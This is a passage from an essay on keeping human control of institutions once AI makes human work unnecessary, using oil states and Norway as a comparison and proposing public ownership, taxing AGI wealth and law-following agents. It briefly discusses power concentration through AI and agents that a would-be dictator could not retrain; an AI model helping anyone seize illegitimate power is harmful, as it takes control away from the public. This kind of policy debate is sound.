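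Countries with oil provide a closer comparison, since their governments can have plenty of money without taxing their citizens. Some have become dictatorships that buy off or suppress opposition. Norway remained a democracy and put much of its oil money into a public fund. It already had strong courts, free elections and an honest civil service when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969. This suggests that people could keep control of institutions that no longer needed their work, if they secured that control while their work was still needed. They could take public ownership of part of the AI industry, for example, or tax AGIs' wealth so that it grew no faster than human wealth. Law-following agents could replace some of the protection that reluctant soldiers and officials now provide, as long as a would-be dictator couldn't retrain them.
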